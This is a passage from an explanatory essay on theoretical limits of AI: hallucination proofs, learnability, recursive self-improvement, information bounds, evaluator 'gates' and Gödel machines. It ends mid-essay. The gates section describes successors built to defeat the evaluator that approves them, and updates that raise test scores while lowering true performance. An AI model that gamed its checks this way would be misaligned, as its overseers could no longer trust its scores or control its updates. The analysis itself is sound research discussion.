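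Legg notes that a simple predictor can still learn any repeating pattern, even if the repeating part is long and random. A short program can also learn every sequence whose first k symbols take at most k³ steps to compute. It tries one candidate program after another, rejecting any that makes a mistake or takes too long, though this search might take an astronomical amount of time. Under Legg's theorem, a predictor has to be complex only if it must also learn sequences with no such time limit.

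### Must every language model give false answers?

Researchers call false or nonsensical output from a language model a hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a stricter definition, under which a model hallucinates if it gives anything other than the correct answer to even one input. They prove that for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a set of inputs and correct answers on which every model on the list makes at least one mistake.

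The proof uses a diagonal argument. It lists every model at every stage of training, and every possible question. It then makes the correct answer to question 0 different from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 different from model 1's, and so on:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
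| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

If there are enough possible answers, the correct answer to question n can differ from the answers of models 1 through n. Model n is then wrong on question n and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes.

But Xu and colleagues define the correct answers in their proof to contradict the models' outputs, whereas real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what any model outputs. The theorem shows only that no model is right under every possible set of correct answers. It doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that real models must hallucinate because the proof's formal world is part of the real one.

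The halting problem gives a better argument, because whether a program stops doesn't depend on the model either. A model that always answers "stops" or "runs forever" must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Otherwise, adding a table to correct its finitely many mistakes would solve the halting problem.

A model can avoid these mistakes by abstaining. For example, it could run the program for a million steps, answer "stops" if the program has stopped, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, and it would be right about infinitely many programs. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but reply that if a model answers any question outside its training data, some possible set of correct answers makes it wrong. Any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, even a well-founded one, could be wrong in the same way.

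The failing inputs might also be so rare that they hardly matter. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but makes a mistake only about once in a million uses.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. Their proof makes no assumptions about which answers are correct, so it covers even the sets of answers that Xu and colleagues construct. It uses a program that simply memorises the answers to short questions. If nearly all questions have at most 20 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples for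 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

Suzuki and colleagues use this method, which they don't recommend, to argue that when hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument. This seems right, although their proof doesn't show that a realistic amount of data would be enough.

### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

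A problem is intractable if every method for solving it takes infeasibly long when the problem is large. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. The engineer needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.

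The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. One receives examples labelled 0 or 1, together with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which is true. According to van Rooij and colleagues, a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this problem is intractable. The argument then goes like this:

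1. Suppose a fast method could learn human-like behaviour from examples.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each example as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. If the program does better than chance, the labels are predictable, and if not, they aren't.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So no fast method can learn human-like behaviour.

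Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. A method that learns how people behave doesn't have to work on arbitrary examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The proof treats human behaviour as if it could be almost any pattern of data that a computer can generate quickly, so it shows only that no fast method can learn all such patterns.

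Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than a certain level, which is easy.

This objection defeats the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even their low standard. That is hard to believe for written language, since language models predict the next token in human text far more accurately than random guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

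A better proof might still exist, and it could use the fact that people can follow complicated algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that no learner could predict the result from examples. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and Guerzhoy notes that learning may become easier if the data includes their intermediate steps. He also says that a proof would probably have to account for a learner's inductive biases, the assumptions that make some patterns easier for it to learn than others. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning human-like behaviour is infeasible, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is feasible.

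### Worst cases and ordinary programs

An impossibility theorem usually concerns the worst case, and the cases that matter in practice may be much easier. Although no program can solve the halting problem, some programs can prove that a great deal of ordinary software stops. They often do this by finding a quantity that gets smaller each time a loop repeats and can't keep shrinking forever. For example, a loop that removes one item from a list each time must stop when the list is empty.

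In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described a tool of this kind, later called Terminator, that could handle more than 20,000 lines of code. They tested it on Windows device drivers, which can freeze a computer if they get stuck in a loop. When the tool can't find a proof, it gives the programmer an example of how the code might run forever.

Problems that are solvable but hard in the worst case can also be manageable in practice. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Xu and colleagues list it among the problems that language models are prone to hallucinate on. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time model can solve every case, but engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers on very large formulas to check chip designs.

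Simple programs can be hard cases too. In the Collatz problem, a program of a few lines starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It has stopped for every starting number tried, up to at least 10²⁰, but nobody has proved that it always stops.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that theorems such as Rice's rule out 100% guarantees of security. That matters more when a single failure would be disastrous than when occasional failures are acceptable. A designer can avoid the hardest cases by using only programs that come with a proof of the required property, but this means rejecting some safe programs.

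### Do people have the same limits?

If the human mind computes nothing that a Turing machine can't, people can't solve the halting problem either. Mathematicians have failed for decades to solve the Collatz problem, which is consistent with this. People often invent new methods of proof when old ones fail, but nobody has shown that they could always do so.

The diagonal argument about false answers applies to people even if their minds aren't computers. Given any list of people and the answers each would give to every question, one can construct a set of correct answers that each person gets wrong somewhere. Xu and colleagues also consider it hard for language models to write out every string of a given length using two letters. No person could do this for strings of 40 letters, because there are about a trillion of them.

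Legg's theorem also applies to people if their brains learn by a computable process. The human genome contains about six billion bits, so if it fully described how a newborn learns, there would be a sequence of roughly that complexity or less that the child could never learn to predict. Schooling adds only a finite amount of information, so some sequences would still be unlearnable. Children nevertheless learn to behave like people, even with very imperfect data, presumably because they are born with suitable inductive biases.

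Anyone who has a copy of an AI system's code and weights can run it to find out what it will predict and then do the opposite. The same theorem applies to people, but they are harder to exploit this way in practice because nobody can run a copy of a human brain.

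## Can a program write a program better than itself?

A program can write another program that does better than it does at a given task, and a home computer can do this for noughts and crosses within a minute. If the first program gets no outside data, the second can contain hardly any more information than the first. This limits skill much less than it seems to, because a program can often play better by using the results of a long computation, without any extra information.

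### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If she was right, a program could hardly write anything better than its programmer had planned.

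Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but someone who types them into a computer doesn't know what those moves are.

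Turing also proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it, so that the machine would do most of the work. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) quotes his estimate that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind directly.

Lovelace was right that a computer follows orders, but one possible order is to search for a better program.

### Generate and test

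Take any test that gives a program a score and cuts it off after a fixed time. Suppose a program plays a game using some strategy Q. When asked to improve, it does the following:

1. It generates every program up to a certain length, including Q.
2. It runs each one on the test until the time limit.
3. It outputs the program with the highest score.

Because Q is one of the candidates, the output never scores lower than Q. It scores higher unless Q is already the best program of that length for the test. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the time limit stops any program that would run for ever. A higher score may not mean that the new program is better.

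Trying every possible program is hopeless in practice. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, about the length of 12 characters of text. At a billion a second, testing them all would take thousands of times the age of the universe. Useful systems try promising candidates first, such as small changes to the best program so far.

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* sketches a proof that no program can deliberately improve itself. If a program rewrites itself and the new version solves a problem the original supposedly couldn't, then the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original could solve the problem after all. This is correct if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time", and it shows that the new program belongs to the same computability class as the original. It doesn't apply when the test has a time limit. In *contra anton on kolmogorov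 complexity and recursive self*, an online discussion of a similar argument, a commenter notes that the second AI exists even if one says that the first AI did the job by building it.

### A worked example: noughts and crosses

A short program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by trying every legal move, every reply, and so on until the game ends, then choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. To choose the first move, it examines 549,946 positions. Many of these are repeats, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

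The same program can write a second player. For each of the 4,520 positions in which the game isn't over, it works out the best move and prints the position and the move. It also prints a short instruction for looking them up. In Python, the searching program takes fewer than 1,000 characters, including the code that prints the table. The table takes about 45,000, with nine characters for each position and one for the move.

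| | Searching program | Table player |
|---|---|---|
| Length | under 1,000 characters | about 45,000 characters |
| Kolmogorov complexity | under 1,000 characters | under 1,000 characters |
| Positions examined for the first move | 549,946 | 1 |
| Play without a clock | never loses | the same moves |
| Play with a limit of 1,000 positions per move | can't finish its first move | never loses |

When time counts, the second program beats the searching program that wrote it, but only because the search has already been done. Although the second program is much longer, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the searching program, because the searching program prints it.

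### How much information can a closed program add?

A closed program receives no data after it starts and uses no random numbers. Suppose such a program, p, has just written a new program after running for t steps. One can describe the new program with three pieces of text:

1. the shortest description of p, which takes K(p) bits
2. the number t, which takes about log₂ t bits
3. a fixed instruction to run p for t steps and print the program it has just written, which takes some constant number of bits, c

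So the new program's Kolmogorov complexity is at most

K(p) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + c

The third term, which *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) gives in its exact bound for K(t), covers the bits needed to mark where the number t ends. If a computer had carried out 10¹⁵ steps every second since the beginning of the universe, the terms containing t would total less than 125 bits, or about 15 characters of text. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) uses 10¹²³ steps for the whole universe and gets only about 400 bits.

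If p writes one program and stops, the description doesn't need t, because "run p until it stops" is enough. *Differential information theory* (2021) puts the increase in that case at no more than one bit.

A machine can output a machine slightly more complex than itself, although some people conclude that it never can. In a 2008 email discussion, Peter de Blanc imagined a machine that prints a copy of itself with a model number one higher. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some machine in the series must print one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the example but replied that this kind of complexity isn't what matters. Model one million needs about 20 bits for its number, but it can do nothing that model one couldn't.

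The computer scientist Matt Mahoney used the same reasoning to limit how much a self-improving program's complexity can grow. He considered an endless sequence of programs in which each program outputs the next, and the next does better at a fixed goal. The first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program, so its complexity exceeds the first program's by at most about log₂ n bits. After a million generations, this is about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's result to imply that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

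The limit applies only to closed systems, and Mahoney chose his definition of self-improvement to match that restriction. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes messages in which he says that self-improvement must not use outside information that wasn't available at the start. He would count books about how to write books, and perhaps software for designing faster computers, but not machine learning, education or evolution. He also concedes that, under his formal definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program whose output improves with more time.

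### Complexity is not skill

The commenter on the "contra anton" post compares AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, after one game of practice against itself and after 10²⁰ games. The descriptions of the two versions differ by about four characters, which specify the number of games. But the second version is much better for anybody who wants to play Go without waiting for 10²⁰ practice games.

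McCabe makes a similar point about hardware. A billion identical computers have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as one, but can do far more work. Complexity can also increase while skill falls, for example if somebody adds thousands of random errors to a working program.

A perfect chess player has low complexity too, because the rules and an exhaustive search fit on a few pages. The information bound therefore allows perfect play in any game with short rules, and it also allows a great deal of mathematics. A short program could list every possible proof in order until it reached one of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the first such proof has a very short description, even though mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find one.

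The bound does limit one kind of skill, learning to predict sequences. By Legg's theorem, only a complex predictor can learn every complex sequence, if the sequences may take any amount of time to compute. A closed program therefore can't write a successor that is much more powerful in this sense, however long it runs.

### Data, chance and experiments

If you toss a coin and hide it, neither I nor a more intelligent program I write can work out how it landed without looking. The commenter on the "contra anton" post considers this the true part of the complexity argument, but doubts that people who expect self-improvement have overlooked it. An AI could still gain a lot by drawing more conclusions from what it has and by reading data it hasn't yet used.

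The bound increases by the complexity of any data the program receives. A gigabyte of incompressible data could raise it by as much as eight billion bits. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, so Mahoney's limit does little to constrain them.

Random numbers also raise the bound. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* explains that a simple process combined with a record of many coin tosses acts like a law of very high complexity, most of which comes from the coins. A program can use random bits, though they aren't knowledge, to make a thousand random changes to a design and keep the one that works best. Most software uses pseudorandom numbers, which a short program calculates from a starting value called a seed. These don't escape the bound, but they usually work just as well in a search, which also suggests that the bound measures the wrong thing.

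Experiments give a program facts that it couldn't have calculated from what it already had. A pass-or-fail test of a design supplies at most one bit of information, while a detailed measurement can supply many bits.

If the whole universe is a closed deterministic system, its complexity could hardly grow, but the complexity of a part of it could. *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) makes this point about the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. The complexity of the whole grid can't change by more than log₂ t over t steps, but somebody who watches only a small window sees new patterns arrive and collide, as if the system were open. An AI is only part of the world, so it can learn from the rest.

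### What computation adds

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the work that has gone into an object. The logical depth of a string is the time that a nearly shortest program takes to print it:

depth of x = the least running time of any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than K(x)

Here s is a small allowance for extra program length. Without it, the measured depth could change completely if a much faster program were a single bit longer. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly, and a million coin tosses are shallow because the shortest program contains them. A table of perfect chess moves is probably very deep, since a short program defines it but nobody knows a quick way to compute it.

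Bennett proved that a fast process can turn a shallow string into a deep one only with small probability. A closed program can do it slowly. The complexity of its output grows at most logarithmically with its running time, but the depth can grow almost as fast as the running time.

Depth doesn't measure how much a learner could get out of the result. For this, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a quantity they call epiplexity. Consider all the programs that assign probabilities to the possible contents of a dataset X and run within a time limit T. One of them, P*, minimises

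length of P + expected value of log₂ 1/P(X)

The second term is the number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of P*, so it measures the structure that an observer with limited time can find. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to that observer.

A good pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits whose Kolmogorov complexity stays low. But Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output has almost a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. So a deterministic computation can create information for an observer with limited time, though in this case the information is only noise.

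To find out whether computation can also create structure, they trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. They compared three rules, each of which takes only eight bits to specify:

| Rule | Looks random | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | little | little |
| 30 | as much as possible | almost none |
| 54 | a moderate amount | a lot |

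The models quickly learned everything with rule 15, made no progress with rule 30, and kept improving with rule 54 as they trained for longer. All three rules take about the same amount of computation to run, so computation alone doesn't create anything worth learning.

The evidence for structure is weaker than the evidence for noise. Finzi and colleagues' theorem guarantees an amount of epiplexity that grows only with the logarithm of the data's size, and it depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography. The cellular automaton results are estimates from training neural networks. Finzi and colleagues also warn that structure learned from one dataset may not help with a particular task. Still, their account explains how AlphaZero could start from a short program and end up with megabytes of useful weights, even though this is almost no gain in Kolmogorov complexity.

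### How a program can use its own text

A program that improves itself needs access to its own text. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, because a program that contained its whole text would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows how to avoid this. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states it for Turing machines. For any machine A that takes the text of a program and some other input, there is a machine R that does what A would do if it received R's own text. The proof builds R like this:

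1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs a new program. The new program first runs M on M's own text and calls the result r. It then runs A on r and the other input.
2. Run F on its own text, and call the output R.
3. By step 1, R starts by running F on F's text and calling the result r.
4. But running F on F's text is how we got R in step 2. So r is the text of R.

R contains F rather than a complete copy of itself, and reconstructs its whole text when it runs. If A only prints the text it receives, R prints itself. Fenner mentions a C program that prints itself and is 80 characters long. If A makes changes to a program and keeps the best version, R does this to itself.

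Fenner says the theorem refutes the complaint that machines can't be self-aware. That holds only if self-awareness means having access to one's own code, which is much less than people usually mean by it. Real software can also get that access by opening the file that contains its code.

The theorem removes the problem of storing a program's description of itself, and a machine with growing memory can simulate itself step by step. This answers Yampolskiy's worry that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none for the results. But he is right that a program can't, in general, predict its own behavior in less time than it takes to run.

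The theorem also shows that no program can always find the shortest program equivalent to a given one. Suppose a program S could. Then one could write a program R that uses S to produce shortest programs until it finds one longer than R, and then runs that program. R would do the same thing as a supposedly shortest program but be shorter, which is a contradiction. A program can still shorten many others, but it can't shorten all of them as far as possible.

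### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s von Neumann wondered why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have had more and more complex descendants. He suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, but that above it the process of machines building machines can become "explosive". In 1950 Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, in which a disturbance dies away below a critical size and keeps growing above it, and asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical".

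Von Neumann thought the threshold was connected with self-reproduction. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. The controller has the copier duplicate the machine's own blueprint. The constructor then builds a new machine from the original, and the controller attaches the copy to the new machine. If the blueprint also describes an extra part that reproduction doesn't depend on, random changes to that part's description pass to later generations, and some of them may be improvements.

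This doesn't conflict with the information bound, because von Neumann used "complexity" to mean "the potentiality to do things" rather than the length of a description, and because the random changes come from outside the machine.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply his idea to AI. They use the recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and rewrites its own text. They conjecture that a system can keep rewriting itself without human help only if it starts with this kind of structure, and they call this requirement the introspection threshold. Two theorems support the conjecture. The first is that a program with this structure can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes. The second is that a self-contained program that can do this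 on purpose must have a description of itself and a way to execute it.

Neither theorem addresses improvement, since "any other program" includes worse programs as well as better ones. The second also does not cover systems that improve only part of themselves. AlphaZero, for example, became far stronger without having a description of its own code.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show that current language models have crossed the threshold. They cite mixed results on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained to predict it. In another, models estimated their own settings no better than those of a different system. The structural arguments are less convincing. A computer can copy a file of 16-bit weights exactly, because it is a finite string of bits, which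 answers the argument that a self-description could only be approximate because weights are numbers. The second argument is based on the weights being far too large for the context window, but an agent with the right permissions could read the file a piece at a time, as a Turing machine reads its tape. Developers may have good reasons to withhold those permissions, but doing so wouldn't limit what the system could compute.

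### What working systems have achieved

Arthur Samuel of IBM published a checkers (draughts) program in 1959 that learned, in eight to ten hours of practice, to play better than he did. It judged positions with a formula that combined 16 features from a list of 38, such as how many pieces each side had. One copy of the program adjusted its formula while playing against another copy whose formula was fixed. When the first copy won, the second adopted its formula. The program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player, in 1962, but lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title in 1966. It could choose features from Samuel's list but couldn't invent new ones. Samuel partly agreed with Lovelace, arguing in 1960 that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's.

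Hall reports that later attempts at more open-ended learning stopped making progress. The best known were AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s. Both programs searched for new concepts, and Eurisko also searched for new rules for searching. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepts that many programs could not improve themselves without limit, but not that this must be true of every program. He points out that the scientific community keeps extending what it can learn, so a machine with human-level intelligence could do the same by imitating a whole community.

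AlphaZero, from 2017, combines a slow search with a fast neural network. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to look ahead and find better moves. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the result of the game, which made the next search stronger. This is like writing out the table for noughts and crosses, except that the network has to generalise, because no table could hold all the positions. AlphaZero received the rules of chess but no human games. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

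AlphaZero's training code never changed, but AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, modifies code. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small example of a system speeding up the production of its successors.

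The Darwin Gödel Machine, described the same month, is a coding agent that edits its own code, including the code it uses to make edits. Its score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues stress that it still depends on tests written by people.

Results are much worse without a reliable test. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which language models that criticised and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse. Other studies found that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's text, the output becomes less varied, which researchers call model collapse. AlphaZero also learned from data it had generated, but it had a reliable test because the rules of chess determined who had won each game.

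The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system from Zhang and colleagues, changes the evaluators as well as the agents. It does this in stages, so that the standard doesn't shift too quickly for the agents to learn from it. This could keep the tests useful as the agents get better, but it makes scores from different stages harder to compare.

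## Can a self-improving program know that its successor is better?

A program can prove that certain successors are better than it is, and it can compare any two programs on a test with a time limit. But no program can correctly tell, for every possible successor, whether the successor is a real improvement. A self-improving system therefore has to miss some improvements, accept some changes that make it worse, or settle for a higher score on a limited test.

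### A successor that is good only if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies "gates", programs that accept or reject proposed updates. In practice, a gate might be a set of tests or a language model that reviews code.

In their deliberately simple set-up, a program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate reads the text of the current program and of a proposed successor, and always stops and either accepts or rejects the successor. A gate is sound if it accepts only successors that score higher than the current program, and complete if it accepts every successor that does.

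Suppose the current program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. For any gate, one can write a successor q that does the following:

1. It obtains its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.
2. It runs the gate on p and q.
3. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement, so it is not complete. Therefore, no gate is both sound and complete.

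The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, such as the average reward a robot's controller earns, as long as some program scores higher than another. A real successor also wouldn't need to contain a copy of the gate. The system that produced it might have learned to predict what the gate accepts from seeing many earlier decisions.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

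Judging every possible successor may be too strict a requirement. A searcher has an easier task. If a list of proposals contains any improvements, it only has to pick one. Moser and colleagues also let the searcher read the code of the program that generates the list. But they construct a generator whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. When q runs, it simulates the searcher on this very list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. Since q is an improvement only if the searcher doesn't pick it, the searcher is wrong whether it picks q, a copy of p, or nothing.

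Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and, for any pair of programs, gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. If it stops however the coins fall, there are only finitely many sequences of tosses for a given pair. An ordinary program could run through them all, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept if the total is at least a half. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist.

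Keeping the gate secret makes the successor that defeats it harder to write, but that successor still exists. If the gate stores its earlier decisions, such a successor exists for every possible state of its memory.

Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program. But if a Turing machine can compute everything that a person can, a gate that includes a person can't be perfect either. A person can still help by noticing things that the automatic tests leave out.

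### What a time limit restores

The guarantee returns if the gate's test is made easier. Moser and colleagues change the score so that a program gets 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run every proposal up to its time limit and return the first one that scores higher than p.

The troublesome successor no longer works, because it has to run the searcher as part of its own computation. If there are 100 proposals and each may run for a million steps, the searcher can need more than 100 million steps, so a successor that tries to simulate it runs out of time and scores 0. The limits don't have to be constants, provided the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

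The guarantee needs more assumptions for agents that interact with their surroundings. The number of actions, observations and rounds must be finite, and the searcher must be able to calculate the probability of each observation exactly. Even then, the calculation may be impractical. With ten possible observations per round and 100 rounds, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰ histories to check.

A limited test can also lead a system astray. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the test score and lowers the true score, which counts correct answers however long they take. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

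| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and spoils another. The gate can't detect the loss because it had already counted the slow answers as failures. None of these programs involves self-reference or deception.

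Whether this is a real loss depends on the user. If an answer is worthless to them after a second, version 5 is the best of the six. But the same problem can occur with anything a test leaves out, such as whether code is easy to maintain. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger budget, which would expose the missing answers here. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system that produces the updates adapted to the schedule of these checks.

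### How much of this is new?

Moser and colleagues say that their proofs use only classical tools and that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. For a fixed p, whether a program scores higher than p depends only on what the program computes, so no program can decide this in every case.

They claim three contributions. Their proof constructs a particular successor that defeats the gate, much as real systems exploit their evaluators. Their result about searching covers a task that looks easier than deciding and that Rice's theorem doesn't address. They also identify limits that restore the guarantee. These claims seem fair, though the last result amounts to generate and test with a time limit, which programmers have long used. The result that the true score can fall may be the most useful for developers, because this can happen with ordinary programs and tests.

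The theorems rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete, so they don't show that self-improvement is impossible. Either property is trivial on its own, since a gate is sound if it rejects every successor and complete if it accepts every one.

### The Gödel machine

A more useful gate accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement. Checking a proof is mechanical and always ends, so the gate is sound if its axioms are true. But it misses infinitely many real improvements. With Moser and colleagues' simple score, every improvement it misses is a case in which the current program runs forever but the axioms can't prove that it does.

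Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system on this principle. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, and it can be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its entire initial software, what is known about its surroundings, the cost of each computation, and its goal. The goal might be to maximise

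u = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

where r(t) is the reward at the present time step and T is the end of the machine's life. Because the proof search uses up some of that life, its cost counts too.

The machine works like this:

1. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's software, together with proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that u will be higher if the machine makes a particular rewrite now than if it leaves its software as it is.
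3. As soon as it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. This can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine must prove that rewriting its software now is better than leaving it as it is. Leaving it means continuing to search, and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the requirement guards against taking a small improvement and missing a larger one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for an alternative would be worth less.

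His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, by Gödel's second theorem, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If a Gödel machine's axioms were wrong about its hardware or surroundings, it could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. So the guarantee depends on someone writing down axioms that are true.

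Some useful proofs would be short. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but whose initial program begins with an enormous calculation. It is easy to prove that the machine should stop calculating and press the lever. In other environments, no improvement can be proved. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and argues that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people adopt many improvements without proof, as when engineers try a new design and keep it if it works.

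The other difficulty is finding proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving more to shorter ones. It takes at most a constant factor longer than the best of them, but if the best program is 100 bits long, that program gets only about one part in 10³⁰ of the time. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it would first have to use the original searcher to find a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

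Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in this way on realistic tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why proof is so hard to get for modern AI. Even a tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent instead of helping it, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. No practical set of axioms describes a language model's behaviour well enough to prove whether the tool will help.

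### Löb's theorem

A program that relies on proof has a further difficulty when its successor does too, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Let F be a consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. If F proves "if F proves P, then P is true", then F already proves P.

For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement "if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" seems obvious, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that statement unless it can prove the conjecture itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise the theorem informally by saying that a consistent system can't, in general, prove its own soundness.

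It follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few steps:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the statement "P is false" to F, and call the result F′. By step 1, F′ proves that F does not prove P.
3. If F does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to F causes no contradiction. F′ can follow this reasoning, so F′ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, F′ must be inconsistent. So F and "P is false" contradict each other, which means that F proves P.

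### Why a program can't simply trust its own logic

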